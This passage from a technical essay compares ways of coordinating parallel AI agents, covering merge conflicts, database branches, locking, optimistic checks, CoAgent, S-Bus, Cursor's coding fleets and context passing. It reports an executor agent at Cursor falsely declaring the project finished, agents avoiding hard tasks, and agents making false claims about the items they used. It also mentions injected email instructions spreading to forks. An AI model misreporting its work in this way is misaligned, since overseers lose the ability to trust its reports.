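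The containers also limited accidents with running programs. One instance mistakenly ended its own work by running a command that killed every copy of the shell, including the one running its loop. If all 16 instances had been running under one account on one machine without containers, the same command could have stopped them all.

The arrangement worked well as long as there were many separate problems. Each instance took a different failing test, and once the compiler passed 99% of the tests, each took a different open-source program to compile. Merge conflicts were frequent, but the instances generally resolved them. The next step, compiling the Linux kernel, was a single large task. Every instance reached the same bug, fixed it, and overwrote the others' fixes, so sixteen instances made no more progress than one.

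Carlini does not explain why the claim files failed to prevent this. The instances may have claimed tasks with different names and discovered only later that the same bug was behind them. Since the repository rejects work that isn't based on the latest version, the overwriting presumably happened during merging, when an instance kept its own fix instead of another's.

Carlini solved the problem by changing the test to compile a random majority of the kernel's files with GCC and only the rest with the instances' compiler. If the kernel worked, none of the files in the second group had exposed a bug. If it failed, the test could narrow down the cause by compiling some of those files with GCC instead. Different instances now worked on different files and encountered different bugs. Some failures needed a further step because they occurred only when the instances' compiler compiled both files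 in a pair, not when it compiled just one of them.

UT Austin's *Parallel subagents*, a set of teaching slides, concludes that separate workspaces do not remove dependencies between tasks. The experiment supports this, since progress resumed without any change to the clones or containers. Carlini does not report a run with one instance for comparison, so the experiment is weaker evidence of how much parallel work helped. Large test suites and a trusted compiler to compare with also provided a very strong check on the new compiler's results. Even so, new features often broke old ones near the end of the project, until Carlini added automatic tests that every change had to pass.

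### Merging and its limits

Instances with separate copies have to combine their work eventually. Git does this with a *three-way merge*, which compares both versions with their last common ancestor. If only one side has changed a passage, Git takes that change. If both sides have changed the same lines differently, Git reports a conflict for someone else to resolve.

*AI Agent Pull Requests on GitHub* (2026) distinguishes these textual conflicts from *build conflicts*, where the merged code does not compile, and *semantic conflicts*, where it compiles but behaves wrongly. Textual conflicts are the easiest to count. *AgenticFlict* (2026) simulated merging more than 107,000 pull requests (proposed changes) from coding agents and found textual conflicts in 27.67% of them. It does not yet include a comparable figure for human pull requests in the same projects, so it does not show whether agents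 cause more conflicts than people do.

Semantic conflicts are harder to catch because Git reports a successful merge. Suppose the shop's code has a function that waits for the card processor to confirm a payment and takes the maximum wait in seconds as a parameter. One instance changes the unit to milliseconds and updates the existing call. Another instance adds a new call in a different file with a maximum wait of thirty seconds.

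| Version | Unit the function expects | Existing call | New call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common ancestor | Seconds | Passes 5, waits 5 seconds | None |
| First instance's branch | Milliseconds | Passes 5000, waits 5 seconds | None |
| Second instance's branch | Seconds | Passes 5, waits 5 seconds | Passes 30, waits 30 seconds |
| Merged code | Milliseconds | Passes 5000, waits 5 seconds | Passes 30, waits 0.03 seconds |

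Both branches pass their tests. Git merges them without a warning because the edits are in different places, and the merged code compiles because 30 is a valid number in either unit. The new call times out after 30 milliseconds, and the code treats a payment still in progress as a failure. A test that replaces the card processor with a stub that replies instantly would not catch the mistake.

This failure has the same structure as the canary run on Kubernetes. The first instance searched for calls before the new one existed, and the second instance read the function before its unit changed. Running them one after the other, in either order, would have prevented the error, because the second instance would have seen that the function used milliseconds, or the first would have found the new call and corrected it. The separate workspaces kept both instances from noticing the dependency until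 the merge, though they did not cause it. *Claim Plane* (2026) states that worktrees and branches "isolate bytes", which does not establish that two planned changes are compatible.

The first instance could have exposed the conflict by also renaming the function to include the unit. The new call would then have used a name that no longer existed, so the merged program would have failed to build, or failed as soon as it reached the call. That error is much easier to find than a wrong waiting time. Running the full test suite on the merged code, not only on each branch, also helps to the extent that the tests cover the interaction.

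*Passes Alone, Fails Together* (Xia, Wu and Park, 2026) presents a benchmark for conflicts like this. The same tests were run on each change alone and on the two combined, and only failures that appeared in the combination were counted. In one set of tasks, an agent wrote code that used an existing helper function from Django, a web framework. At the same time, a prepared change renamed the helper, added a required argument or changed its return type. The merged code failed in 105 of 108 runs (97%).

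The result was very different for real changes. Xia and colleagues took 417 pairs of Django pull requests that had touched a common file and had agents redo the work in parallel. Only one of 834 runs produced a failure that neither change caused alone. Their first measurements had suggested many more because of a grading mistake. They had tested each separate change only on its own task's tests but the merged code on both tasks' tests, so some faults caused by a single change looked like conflicts.

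Neither figure measures the ordinary rate of conflict, because the constructed tasks were built to collide, while the real pull requests had already been through human review and were selected to exclude every pair that conflicted textually. The rate for a fleet's unreviewed work presumably falls between the two. The benchmark's three kinds of change are also fairly visible, because a missing name or argument causes an error as soon as the code runs. A change of unit may cause no error, since the name, the number of arguments and the type stay the same. Conflicts also occur in ordinary runs. *When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?* (2026) reports that one agent called another's module with an argument the module did not accept, and 34 tests failed until a third agent repaired the module.

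Telling an agent about the other change helps a great deal. When Xia and colleagues gave the agent a short, accurate message about it, 89 of the 108 constructed runs succeeded. They wrote these messages from completed changes and did not test messages from an instance halfway through its work, when its changes might not yet be settled.

A model can also do the merging. Lyu and colleagues doubt that this is reliable, because the model has to infer from the code alone what each instance intended. An example in *The Specification Gap* (2026) supports their doubt. Two agents wrote parts of the same program, and one stored students, courses and scores as lists while the other used dictionaries, which store values under names. A merging agent produced code that passed 30 of 31 tests when it had the full specification, but only 2 when it had a correct report of the conflicts without the full specification.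 This is a single program, but it suggests that a merging instance needs the original task descriptions more than a report of the conflicts.

Lyu and colleagues compare working in separate copies and merging later to *read committed*, a weak level of database isolation that only prevents a transaction from seeing unfinished changes. This seems too low for Git, because each instance works from a fixed version of the project and Git reports a conflict if two instances have changed the same lines. That is closer to *snapshot isolation*, which prevents lost updates but permits write skew. Even this stronger level doesn't prevent the problems with the canary and the payment function, because in both cases the instances changed different things.

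### Database branches

A *database branch* is a separate, writable version of a database that starts with the same contents as the original. Branches are practical because of *copy-on-write*, in which the branch at first refers to the original's stored data and the system copies a piece of data only when somebody changes it. *BranchBench* (Ang, Durand and colleagues, 2026) describes several ways to build this. The database service Neon marks a point in the database's record of changes and shares every unchanged page with the original. Xata copies blocks of storage beneath an ordinary PostgreSQL database. Dolt stores data in a tree that lets it compare and merge branches much as Git does.

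*Supporting Our AI Overlords* (2025) reports that agents at Neon created 20 times as many branches as people did and reversed changes 50 times as often. Current systems perform poorly under the heaviest use. Ang and colleagues found Neon 25 times slower than Dolt at creating a branch and 1,500 times slower at switching between branches, while Dolt's reads became 5 to 4,000 times slower as branches and changes accumulated. Their tests involve a single agent that explores many alternatives, often through hundreds or thousands of branches, with no one else using the database. Ten support instances with one branch each would put much less load on the system, so these results are weak evidence about whether branches suit a fleet of that size.

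An instance also depends on more than its database. *Agentic Data Environments* (Ang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a Python program with an open database connection. If the operator branches only the database, the program still holds details in memory about tables that may have changed, and if the operator copies only the program, both copies write to the same database. A correct copy has to include everything the running session relies on, such as open files, values in memory and the database behind the connection. Copying the entire machine would achieve that, but doing it often would take a lot of time and storage.

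### Why live systems often cannot be copied

For many systems in daily use, a copy cannot stand in for the original, although everything so far assumes that it can. Lyu and colleagues point out that a Kubernetes cluster in operation is a single system at a single address. An operator can build a second cluster with the same settings, but it will not receive customers' requests, so a fault that depends on those requests may not appear there.

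Copies of live data also go out of date and can lead instances to make conflicting commitments. Suppose the billing and email instances each receive a branch of the shop's order database at nine o'clock. New orders and changes by warehouse staff go only into the original, so by noon both branches are three hours behind. If the warehouse has one lamp left and both branches show it as available, each instance can promise it to a different customer without triggering an error.

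Merging the branches is also difficult. When both branches have increased the same store-credit balance, the system can combine the changes if it knows how much each instance added, because additions give the same result in either order. Lyu and colleagues note that methods based on this property work only for operations that have it, and most business rules do not. If one branch contains a refund for the lamp and the other a replacement, a row-by-row merge would include both without detecting a conflict.

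The shop cannot copy systems that others control, such as the card processor's records. Some companies provide a test account, but a refund made there does not reach a customer, so it tests only whether the request has the right form. Ang and colleagues suggest that outside services should offer separate versions for agents to work on, or that operators should imitate the services by replaying recorded responses. Replaying works only for requests that resemble the recorded ones. A copied workspace can be dangerous if it still contains live credentials, because an instance meant to practise on a copy of the orders could send real refunds.

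## Locks, optimistic checks and repair by the agent

When instances work on one live system, the software between them and it needs a rule for which reads and writes to allow. Databases have used two such rules for decades. *Two-phase locking* makes a transaction wait before it can interfere with another. *Optimistic concurrency control* lets every transaction run and checks for interference at the end. Both guarantee a serializable result, but they were designed for transactions that last a few milliseconds.

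### Two-phase locking

A *lock* marks an object as in use. A transaction takes a *shared lock* before it reads an object and an *exclusive lock* before it writes one. Any number of transactions can hold shared locks on the same object, but an exclusive lock can't coexist with any other lock, so a transaction that requests one has to wait until all other transactions have released their locks on that object. In two-phase locking, a transaction first takes locks and then releases them, and it can't take another once it has released any. In the version that Lyu and colleagues tested, a transaction keeps all its locks until it commits.

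Suppose the billing and email instances need to add €30 and €10 to the store credit of €20. Each takes a shared lock and reads the balance. The billing instance now needs an exclusive lock to write €50, so it waits for the email instance to finish. The email instance needs an exclusive lock to write €30, so it waits for the billing instance. Neither can proceed, which is called a *deadlock*. The database detects the circular wait, picks one transaction as the victim, cancels its changes and restarts it. If the victim is the email instance, the billing instance writes €50 and commits. The email instance then reads €50 and writes €60, which includes both additions.

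Many databases can avoid this particular deadlock by letting a transaction request the stronger lock when it first reads a record it will later change. An agent often doesn't know at that point whether it will change the record, since it may be reading it to find out whether anything needs changing.

### Optimistic concurrency control

Kung and Robinson proposed an alternative to locking in 1981 in *On Optimistic Methods for Concurrency Control*. Their transactions have up to three phases. In the read phase, a transaction reads without restriction and keeps its changes in a private copy. In the validation phase, the database checks whether transactions that committed in the meantime changed anything this one had read. If not, the write phase makes the private changes public. Otherwise, the database discards them and restarts the transaction.

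In the store credit example, both instances read €20 and prepare their new totals. The billing instance commits €50. The email instance then fails validation because the balance it read has changed, so it starts again, reads €50 and writes €60. Neither instance waits, but the email instance does its work twice.

Many systems use a simpler check, in which every record has a version number and a write succeeds only if that number hasn't changed since the writer read it. This protects only the record being written. It would prevent the lost store credit, but the shop could still both refund and replace the same lamp, because each instance writes to a record that the other only reads. Full validation checks everything a transaction has read, so it would reject the refund or the replacement, whichever came second.

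### The price of long tasks and broad reads

If an instance locks a record, reads it and then spends three minutes on inference, no other instance can change the record during that time. With optimistic control, other instances don't have to wait, but if the check fails, the instance loses the three minutes of inference and the work of every tool call it made. The 1981 paper *Concurrency Control in Database Systems* proposed combining the two protocols, partly because the optimistic check fails more often the longer a transaction runs.

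Agents also read far more than they change. Suppose ten instances share a project of 400 files. One reads 20 of them, and while it works, the other nine each make five writes to randomly chosen files. Each of those 45 writes has a 5% chance (20 in 400) of changing a file the first instance has read. The chance that all 45 miss is 0.95^45, or about 10%, so about 90% of the time at least one file it read will have changed by the time it finishes, and an optimistic check would reject its work. If every retry met the same conditions, the instance would need about ten attempts on average. Locking would keep its files unchanged, but on average two or three of the 45 writes would have to wait for it. If the instance had read only five files, the chance that any of them changed would fall to 43%.

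Live systems also make both methods harder to use. Optimistic control needs a private place to keep unfinished changes, and locking needs a way to cancel a deadlock victim's changes. Lyu and colleagues point out that a running Kubernetes cluster provides neither by itself, because a command has to take effect there before the agent can see what it did.

The overhead of these methods depends on how much work counts as one transaction. In *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies*, Khan (2026) measured much less overhead than the argument so far suggests. He compared unprotected runs with locking and with an optimistic method, using 1,800 sessions with GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on three workloads. The optimistic method used about 8% more tokens on one workload, and he could not otherwise distinguish its token use from that of unprotected runs. Locking used up to 1.6 times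 as many tokens as unprotected runs with GPT-4o and up to 2.3 times as many with Claude.

An operation in Khan's model is one read, one stretch of generation and one write, so a failed check loses a single generation rather than a task of many steps. Shorter transactions lose less work when a check fails, but they also protect less. If the billing instance validates each step separately, it can read the refund record in one transaction and send a replacement in a later one that no longer checks that record. Yang and colleagues describe a similar trade-off in how much an instance locks. Locking single functions lets more agents work at once than locking whole files, but the system must track more locks.

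### Cursor's experiments

The fullest account of locks in a large fleet of agents comes from Cursor, which makes a coding tool. *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* and *Towards self-driving codebases*, both by Lin, describe a series of attempts to have many agents build a web browser from scratch.

In the first design, all agents had equal standing and used a shared file to claim tasks and report progress. An agent had to lock the file before updating it, but agents held the lock too long or forgot to release it. Some failed while holding it, some tried to take a lock they already had, and some updated the file without locking it. More prompting did not help. Even when the agents used the lock correctly, they spent most of their time waiting, and twenty agents did only as much work as two or three would have (one to three, in the later account).

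These are two separate faults. Database software takes and releases locks automatically, so a transaction can't omit either step. Cursor left both steps to the models. A better harness could handle them instead, but agents would still have to wait for locks.

Cursor then replaced the lock with an optimistic check that let agents read the file freely but rejected a write if the file had changed since the agent last read it. Lin calls this simpler and more robust, though it did not end the confusion. With nobody in charge, agents also avoided hard tasks and made small, safe changes, and the work continued without progress. No concurrency protocol addresses this problem.

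The next versions divided the roles. A planner wrote the plan, an executor was responsible for completing it and assigned tasks to workers, and a judge decided whether another round was needed. This worked much better, but each round took as long as its slowest worker. Cursor then merged the planner into the executor, which had too much to do and began to sleep at random, do the workers' jobs itself and declare the project finished when it wasn't. In the final design, a root planner divides the goal into tasks and hands large parts of it to subplanners, which can do the same. Each worker takes one task, works in its own copy of the repository, and reports back to the planner that assigned the task. Workers don't talk to each other. Cursor also removed an agent that checked and merged all the workers' changes, because hundreds of workers had to wait for it.

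Most coordination now happened when tasks were divided, before two workers could edit the same file. Cursor tolerated the conflicts that remained. When it had required every commit to be free of errors, one small mistake could stop the system, because agents left their own tasks to work on the same fix. Once it dropped the requirement, the error rate stayed "small and constant", according to Lin, and other agents soon repaired most errors. He suggests that such a system needs a separate release branch, where an agent periodically takes a snapshot and cleans it up. The fleet peaked at about 1,000 commits an hour and ran for a week without help.

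A code project suits this approach because the compiler finds many errors and a later commit can repair them. A shop that tolerated a small, steady rate of double refunds would not get the same benefit, because it would correct each one only after paying out the money.

The evidence is also informal. Cursor changed models along the way, each redesign altered several things at once, and Lin gives throughput in commits, which is a poor measure of their quality. Cursor's later results cast doubt on the idea that conflicts settle by themselves. In *Agent swarms and the new model economics*, Lin reports a test in which the old fleet and a redesigned one each tried to rebuild the SQLite database in Rust from its manual. With the model Grok 4.5, the old fleet made 68,000 commits in two hours and ran into more than 70,000 merge conflicts, at a rising rate, until Cursor paused it. The new fleet had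 fewer than 1,000 conflicts in four hours. The old fleet's most contested file accounted for 7,771 conflicts, from 1,173 different agents, so writes in a real project are far from evenly spread across the files.

Lin also changed his view of the workers. He first wrote that they could handle conflicts themselves, but in the later post he reports that they did it badly, either overwriting the other agent's change or giving up their own. A neutral agent now resolves conflicts for both sides. In one case, Cursor went back to something like a lock. When a worker reports that a file has grown too large, the system blocks new commits to it while another agent splits it up. Because the system manages the block, no agent has to remember to unlock the file.

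### Fixing an order in advance

An operator who knows which tasks affect each other can run those in order and the rest in parallel. Mraz, Şerban and colleagues (2026), in *Tracking State Footprints*, tested this on a change to Django in which one agent removed an argument from a core component and three others updated the code and tests that used it. They ran the job with two models, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, and averaged the results over five runs.

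Mraz and colleagues ran a plan that listed which tasks had to wait for others. It took about 40% less time than running everything in sequence, but it produced broken code. One agent started after the core edit, as planned, but still relied on an attribute that the edit had deleted, because the plan didn't list that dependency. That agent and one of the other two also wrote to the same test file. Mraz and colleagues then gave the failed plan back to the planning model, which found the missing dependencies and wrote a new plan. The new plan worked with both models and ran 1.23 times as fast as the sequential version, using about the same number of tokens.

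The correct plan therefore saved about 19% of the time, less than half of what the incorrect plan had appeared to save. The comparison presumably also leaves out the failed run that exposed the dependencies. Mraz and colleagues acknowledge that an agent's reads and writes are not fixed before it starts. If a planner misses one, there is no protection during the run.

### How CoAgent works

Lyu and colleagues' system, CoAgent, also fixes an order before the agents start, but it doesn't need to know where they will conflict. Most changes to things an agent has read make no difference to it, and CoAgent relies on this. In the example with 400 files, if only one in ten changes to a file affected the plan of an instance that had read it, the chance of a change that mattered would be about 20% instead of 90%. A database can't tell which changes matter, but a language model may be able to.

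CoAgent sits between the agents and their tools, and every tool declares which objects a call reads and writes. Each agent receives a rank at launch, and then all the agents start at once. The final state has to match the one they would have produced by running one at a time in rank order. CoAgent handles reads, writes and changed premises differently.

In CoAgent, an agent reading shared state should see the changes of lower-ranked agents and none of the changes of higher-ranked ones. If a higher-ranked agent has already edited a file, CoAgent shows the reader a saved copy from before the edit. For state that has no file to copy, such as the list of running containers, CoAgent records the result of the read after every write and returns the recording that reflects only the writes the reader should see. If neither method works, as with an arbitrary database query, CoAgent undoes the higher-ranked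 writes, runs the query, and tells the agents whose writes it undid.

*Writes* take effect immediately, so they can arrive in the wrong order. For example, a lower-ranked agent may write to a ticket after a higher-ranked one has already done so. If the higher-ranked agent replaced the old value, the late write would have been overwritten anyway, so CoAgent only records it. If the higher-ranked agent's write built on the old value, CoAgent undoes that write, applies the late one and then reapplies the higher-ranked one. It can do this because tools register their inverses in advance, a form of compensation. A tool that deletes a database, for example, first saves the contents. Tools with no inverse, such as one that sends email, have to wait until every lower-ranked agent has committed.

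If a lower-ranked agent changes something that a higher-ranked agent has already read, CoAgent adds a notice with the new value to the higher-ranked agent's context before that agent's next step. The higher-ranked agent then decides whether its plan depended on the old value. If it did, the agent repairs only the affected actions.

Notices go only from lower-ranked agents to higher-ranked ones. Lyu and colleagues show why with the two agents, one of which sets x to half of y while the other sets y to half of x. If both numbers start at 8 and both agents act at once, each writes 4. With notices in both directions, each agent learns that the other's number is now 4 and writes 2, then 1, and so on without end. With one-way notices, the first agent sets x to 4 and gets no notice about y. The second learns that x is 4, sets y to 2 and stops, which gives the same result as running the agents one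 after the other in that order.

### CoAgent's results

Lyu and colleagues compared five ways of running the ten pairs of conflicting tasks on which uncoordinated agents had mostly failed, again with ten runs of each pair.

| Method | Correct runs | Speed relative to serial | Tokens relative to serial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serial | The reference | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Uncoordinated | 13% | About 1.5 | Near 1 |
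| Two-phase locking | Far more than uncoordinated | 1.04 | Well above 1 |
| Optimistic control | Far more than uncoordinated | 0.93 | 1.83 |
| CoAgent | About 5% below serial | 1.4 | 1.15 |

Two agents can halve the time only if their tasks are equally long, so the speedup of about 1.5 without coordination is roughly the most that any method could reach here. CoAgent kept most of that speedup. Locking produced 0.81 deadlocks per run, usually because both agents had read broadly at the start and then each needed to change something the other had locked. Optimistic control aborted an agent 0.95 times per run and was slower than running the tasks in sequence.

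In the canary release, running the two instances in sequence took 50.2 seconds. Without coordination they took 31.8 seconds and left the canary on the wrong image. With locking they took 53.1 seconds because they deadlocked after about 16 seconds, and the canary instance lost its work and spent about 21 seconds suspended. With optimistic control they took 63.7 seconds because the canary instance finished, failed validation and discarded about 32 seconds of work. With CoAgent they took 32.8 seconds. When the repair instance changed geo's image, the canary instance received a notice, read the image again and corrected the canary with one command, finishing 6.4 seconds after the change.

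The comparison probably somewhat understates how well the older protocols can perform. In the locking runs, a victim restarted with an empty context. An agent that kept its notes could presumably redo its task faster, since it would already know what to look for. The tests also ran only two agents at a time, on tasks that Lyu and colleagues had paired to conflict. On tasks that rarely conflict, optimistic control would rarely abort an agent, and its overhead would shrink.

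### When the model misjudges a notice

Lyu and colleagues prove that CoAgent's results are serializable, but the proof assumes that a notified agent always recognizes whether a change affects its plan and repairs exactly what depended on it. Unlike locking, CoAgent therefore relies on the model's judgment for correctness. If the model wrongly dismisses a notice, the result is the same kind of damage as in an uncoordinated run.

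In five of the 100 CoAgent runs, the agent received a notice and misjudged its relevance, which accounts for the gap to serial execution. With only 100 runs, the true rate could plausibly be between 2% and 11%. This rate is also per run, and each run had two agents. In a larger fleet, an agent might receive many notices that matter. If it had a 5% chance of misjudging each one, it would misjudge at least one of 20 notices 64% of the time. The rate per notice may well be lower than 5%, and Lyu and colleagues expect it to fall with stronger models than the low-cost v4-flash they used, but they did not test this.

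The opposite mistake, treating an irrelevant notice as important, does less harm because the agent wastes some tokens on checking. For a task like a refund, an operator could accept that waste and have the instance reread the record after every notice, even one the model classifies as irrelevant.

The proof also assumes that every action on shared state goes through a tool that declares what it touches. A general command line doesn't declare this, so CoAgent can't allow it. Instead, a separate agent, the ToolSmith, builds tools that make these declarations on request. It built 25 tools over 71 cloud-repair tasks, and agents using them completed 63 of the tasks, compared with 45 for agents with a plain command line. The restriction therefore need not make agents less capable. Lyu and colleagues attribute the improvement to the hints that a list of tools gives about what to check, so the result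 is not evidence for the protocol.

CoAgent does not track changes that people or programs make outside it. If a warehouse employee changes the lamp order by hand, for example, no instance receives a notice.

### Reconstructing what an agent has read

An optimistic check is only as good as its list of what the agent read. CoAgent gets that list from declarations in the tools. Khan (2026), in *S-Bus*, obtains it from ordinary web traffic, with no change to the agents' code. S-Bus is a server that stores shared text in named items, and it logs each item an agent fetches along with the version it delivered. When the agent submits a change, the server does the following:

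1. It collects the agent's logged reads.
2. It blocks other commits for a moment.
3. It compares the logged version of every other item with the current one, and rejects the change if any has moved on.
4. It checks in the same way that nobody has changed the item the agent is writing to.
5. It saves the change, raises the item's version number and lets other commits through.

In Khan's example, one agent writes a database migration based on version 3 of a shared description, which names PostgreSQL as the database. Another agent then changes the database to SQLite in version 4. S-Bus rejects the migration, and the first agent rereads the description and rewrites the migration. The web has had conditional writes since 1999, but they check only the item being written, so here they would check the migration and not the description. S-Bus does not track searches, so it would not detect that the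 repair instance's list of deployments was outdated.

Khan logged 8,400 steps by agents running on GPT-4o-mini to measure how much of their reading the server can see. Only 26.1% of the items the agents used were fetched in the same step. The rest came from text already in the conversation. S-Bus keeps its log for the whole session, so an item fetched at step 5 is still listed when the agent relies on it at step 12. In a later experiment, the log contained 99.8% of the items that agents said they had used, 44.3% from the same step and 55.5% from earlier ones. Lyu and colleagues cite the 26.1% figure as a weakness because it leaves 74% of reads invisible, but that figure excludes items fetched in earlier steps.

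That figure relies on the agents' own reports, which were unreliable. In one experiment, Khan had agents list the items they had used at every step. Two language models and a human annotator then judged 400 of these claims. The models judged 32% to be false, meaning that the agent had not used the item, while the human judged 49% to be false. The main model judge and the human almost always agreed on the 93 cases that both found clear, so the gap probably comes from the many unclear ones.

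Khan's conclusion that the log covers less than 70% of the items agents really used does not follow. Suppose agents report 1,000 uses, of which the log contains 998 and only 680 are genuine. At most two of the genuine uses can be missing from the log, so it covers at least 678 of the 680. False claims do make the reports a poor basis for conflict checks, because a server that trusted them would reject changes over items the agent had never relied on. A conflict could get through if an agent used an item and left it out of its report, but the rate of false claims doesn't measure how often that happens. Searching the agents' text for the names of items found only 7.3% of the uses they reported, while separate models that read the text found between 59% and 77%.

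Khan tested the check in 80 trials in which four agents planned a data pipeline together, each writing one part and reading all four. With the check off, 590 of 639 changes relied on an outdated version of something the agent had read, compared with none of 638 with it on. When the check was on, the agents recovered from about 15 rejections per trial by rereading and retrying. Retries become a serious problem when many agents write to the same item. With 16 agents writing to one item, 85.6% of attempts failed, and an agent would need about 19 attempts for a 95% chance of success.

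An outdated version is not necessarily harmful, however. In 600 trials where each agent wrote to its own item, Khan's model judge found all the results coherent, whether or not the agents had worked from current text. In another 180 trials, where agents wrote to a single shared item, the final text contradicted itself in every trial with the check on and in 85.6% with it off. The check preserved every agent's contribution, including those that contradicted each other, whereas without it later writes erased many of the earlier ones.

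## Passing conversational state between instances

Locks and version checks protect records, but much of what an instance relies on exists only in a conversation, such as what the user has ruled out or why the instance dropped an earlier plan. Other instances don't have this information unless the harness passes it on. The problem is most common when one instance (the *lead*) starts others (*subagents*) to do parts of its task.

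### Four ways to pass on a conversation

With a *fresh context*, a new instance receives a description of its task but none of the conversation that led to it. Ordinary subagents in Claude Code work this way. According to Anthropic's documentation, they also get their own standing instructions and basic details such as the current folder, and they return only a summary. The built-in subagents for searching and planning start without the project's instruction file, so they don't receive any rules a team has written there. Anything the lead agent leaves out of the description is lost. In an example from Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025), the lead asked for research on "the semiconductor shortage", and one subagent investigated the car industry's 2021 chip crisis while two others duplicated each other's work on 2025 supply chains. But mistakes in the lead's conversation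 don't carry over either, unless the lead repeats them in the description.

A *fork* copies the whole conversation into a new instance. The two then continue separately, and neither sees what happens in the other. The copy includes any errors in the conversation, such as a misread order number or an outdated balance, and any malicious instructions from a customer's email, so every fork starts with them.

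A *written summary* condenses the conversation. *Don't Build Multi-Agents* (Yan, 2025) suggests using a separate model to reduce a long history to its key details, events and decisions, and warns that this is hard to get right. An instance that receives a summary can't tell what is missing. If the summary states that a customer wants a refund when she only asked whether one was possible, every recipient starts from that error, and a summary of the summary may add others. Anthropic reduces the loss by having subagents save their full work in files and send the lead agent a reference to it.

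With a *shared transcript*, all instances write their messages and tool results to one log that every instance can read. Little information is lost as long as they read it, but a false statement can reach all of them. Anthropic's *Multi-agent coordination patterns* (2026) describes a similar arrangement, in which agents write their findings to a common store, and warns of loops where agents keep responding to each other's notes without making progress.

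The costs differ greatly. Suppose a lead instance has a conversation of 40,000 *tokens* (the word fragments in which providers measure text) and starts five new instances. A task description takes 500 tokens and a summary takes 2,000. Each new instance then produces 10,000 tokens of its own.

| Arrangement | What is lost | Tokens passed to the five instances | Errors that spread |
|---|---|---|---|
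| Fresh context | Everything the description omits | 2,500 | Mistakes and gaps in the description |
| Written summary | Whatever the summarizing model drops | 10,000, after reading 40,000 to write it | Omissions and distortions in the summary |
| Fork | Everything after the copy | 200,000 | Every error made before the copy |
| Shared transcript | What nobody writes down or an instance has not yet read | 400,000 | Any error by any instance, at any time |

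With ten instances, the forks would receive 400,000 tokens, but the shared transcript would need 1.3 million, because each instance reads what all the others write. A long opening also adds to the tokens processed at every step, since the model works from the whole context each time. A fresh context can use more tokens than the table shows if the instance has to repeat the lead's searches.

### An instruction that arrives too late

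Suppose an employee of the shop is working with instance A on a batch of broken lamps. At 10:00, A starts instance B to write to the supplier. At 10:02, while B is drafting the message, the employee tells A, "Do not contact the supplier." At 10:03, B is ready to send the message.

If B started with a fresh context, its task is still to write to the supplier, so it sends the message. A fork also sends it, because at 10:00 A's conversation did not yet contain the instruction. A summary written at 10:00 would lack the instruction too. One written at 10:02 might include it, but could also soften it to "the user would rather not involve the supplier yet", and B would have to receive the summary before sending the message. All three methods would have worked if A had started B after the instruction, although with a fresh context A would have had to mention it.

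A shared transcript contains the instruction from 10:02, but B sees it only if B rereads the log before sending or the harness adds new entries to B's context. If B last read the log at 10:01, its information about what the user wants is out of date.

A more reliable method is to store the instruction where the email tool can check it. A, or the harness, marks the supplier's record "no contact", and the tool blocks any message to that address while the mark is there. This works whatever B's context contains, provided the tool checks and sends in one step, so that nobody can add the mark in between. However, A might not set the mark if it thinks the instruction covers only its own actions, when the employee presumably meant that nobody should contact the supplier.

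### What prompt caching shares

*Prompt caching* makes forks cost less than you would expect from their token counts. As a model processes text, it computes intermediate results for each token that depend only on that token and the ones before it. A provider can store these results for a while. If a later request to the same model begins with the same tokens, the provider loads the stored results and computes only the rest. The match ends at the first difference, so a harness that puts the current time at the top of every prompt gets almost no benefit.

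According to Anthropic's documentation, forks in Claude Code keep the conversation's own prompt and exact set of tools. This helps keep the opening identical. If cached text costs a tenth of the normal price, the 200,000 tokens passed to the five forks cost as much as 20,000 ordinary ones.

Caching only lets instances reuse processing, so it cannot add the sentence "do not contact the supplier" to B's context. The message threads that Anthropic announced in November 2026 let software send a conversation once and then only what is new, but B presumably still would not receive A's thread unless the software gave it access.

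Caching can nevertheless reveal something about other people's prompts, because cached requests return faster. If all of a provider's customers share one cache, an outsider can send a guessed text and time the response. A fast response suggests that somebody recently sent a prompt with the same opening. *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs* (Gu, Li and colleagues, 2025) measured response times and detected caches shared between customers at seven providers, including OpenAI. The timing confirms guesses about a prompt but does not display its text. The audit is too old to show which providers still share caches. A provider can prevent this leak by keeping a separate cache for each customer.

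### The dispute between Cognition and Anthropic

Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, published Yan's essay on 12 June 2025. Anthropic described its research system the next day and gave apparently opposite advice.

Yan, a co-founder of Cognition, argues that instances need the full record of earlier work, because a task description omits details that affect its meaning. He also argues that every action involves unwritten decisions, which parallel instances make differently. In his example, two subagents build a copy of the game Flappy Bird, one making the background and the other the bird. With only task descriptions, one might build scenery from Super Mario and the other a bird that moves wrongly. If both receive the full history, they understand the task, but their graphics may still clash because neither sees the other's work in progress. A fork therefore provides the full record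 but does not prevent conflicting decisions. Yan recommends using one instance with a single continuous context by default, and summarizing the context if it grows too long.

Anthropic's system is meant for a different kind of task. It answers research questions that involve more material than one context can hold and that divide into independent searches. A lead agent typically starts three to five subagents, which search at the same time and report back. In one test, the task was to find every board member of the information technology companies in the S&P 500. A single agent failed after slow, sequential searches, while the team divided up the work and found the answers. On Anthropic's internal test, a team led by Claude Opus 4 with Claude Sonnet 4 subagents did 90.2% better than Opus 4 alone.

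This result does not show that a team is better for the same money. Anthropic reports that single agents use about four times as many tokens as a chat and multi-agent systems about fifteen times as many, so a team uses nearly four times as many as one agent. On BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure information online, token use alone explained 80% of the variation in performance. Anthropic attributes the success of multi-agent systems mainly to using enough tokens. A single agent might not be able to use that many, since its context would fill up, but the published comparison does not separate the effect of using more tokens from the effect of using several agents. Yan gives no measurements.

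The two positions overlap more than their titles suggest. Anthropic considered multi-agent systems a poor fit for tasks with many dependencies between agents, and observed that most coding offers less work that can be done in parallel than research does. Yan approved of subagents that only answer a question, which is how Claude Code used them at the time. They still disagreed about running several such subagents at once. Yan expected their answers to conflict, whereas Anthropic relied on the lead agent to reconcile them. A lead agent can reconcile two lists of board members much more easily than two styles of graphics already built into a game.

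### What the two companies have found since

Yan still favoured single agents in September 2025, according to jxnl.co's *Why Cognition does not use multi-agent systems* (2025). By April 2026 he had changed his position somewhat. *Multi-Agents* (Yan, 2026) reports that teams of agents work if several instances contribute ideas or checks and only one writes.

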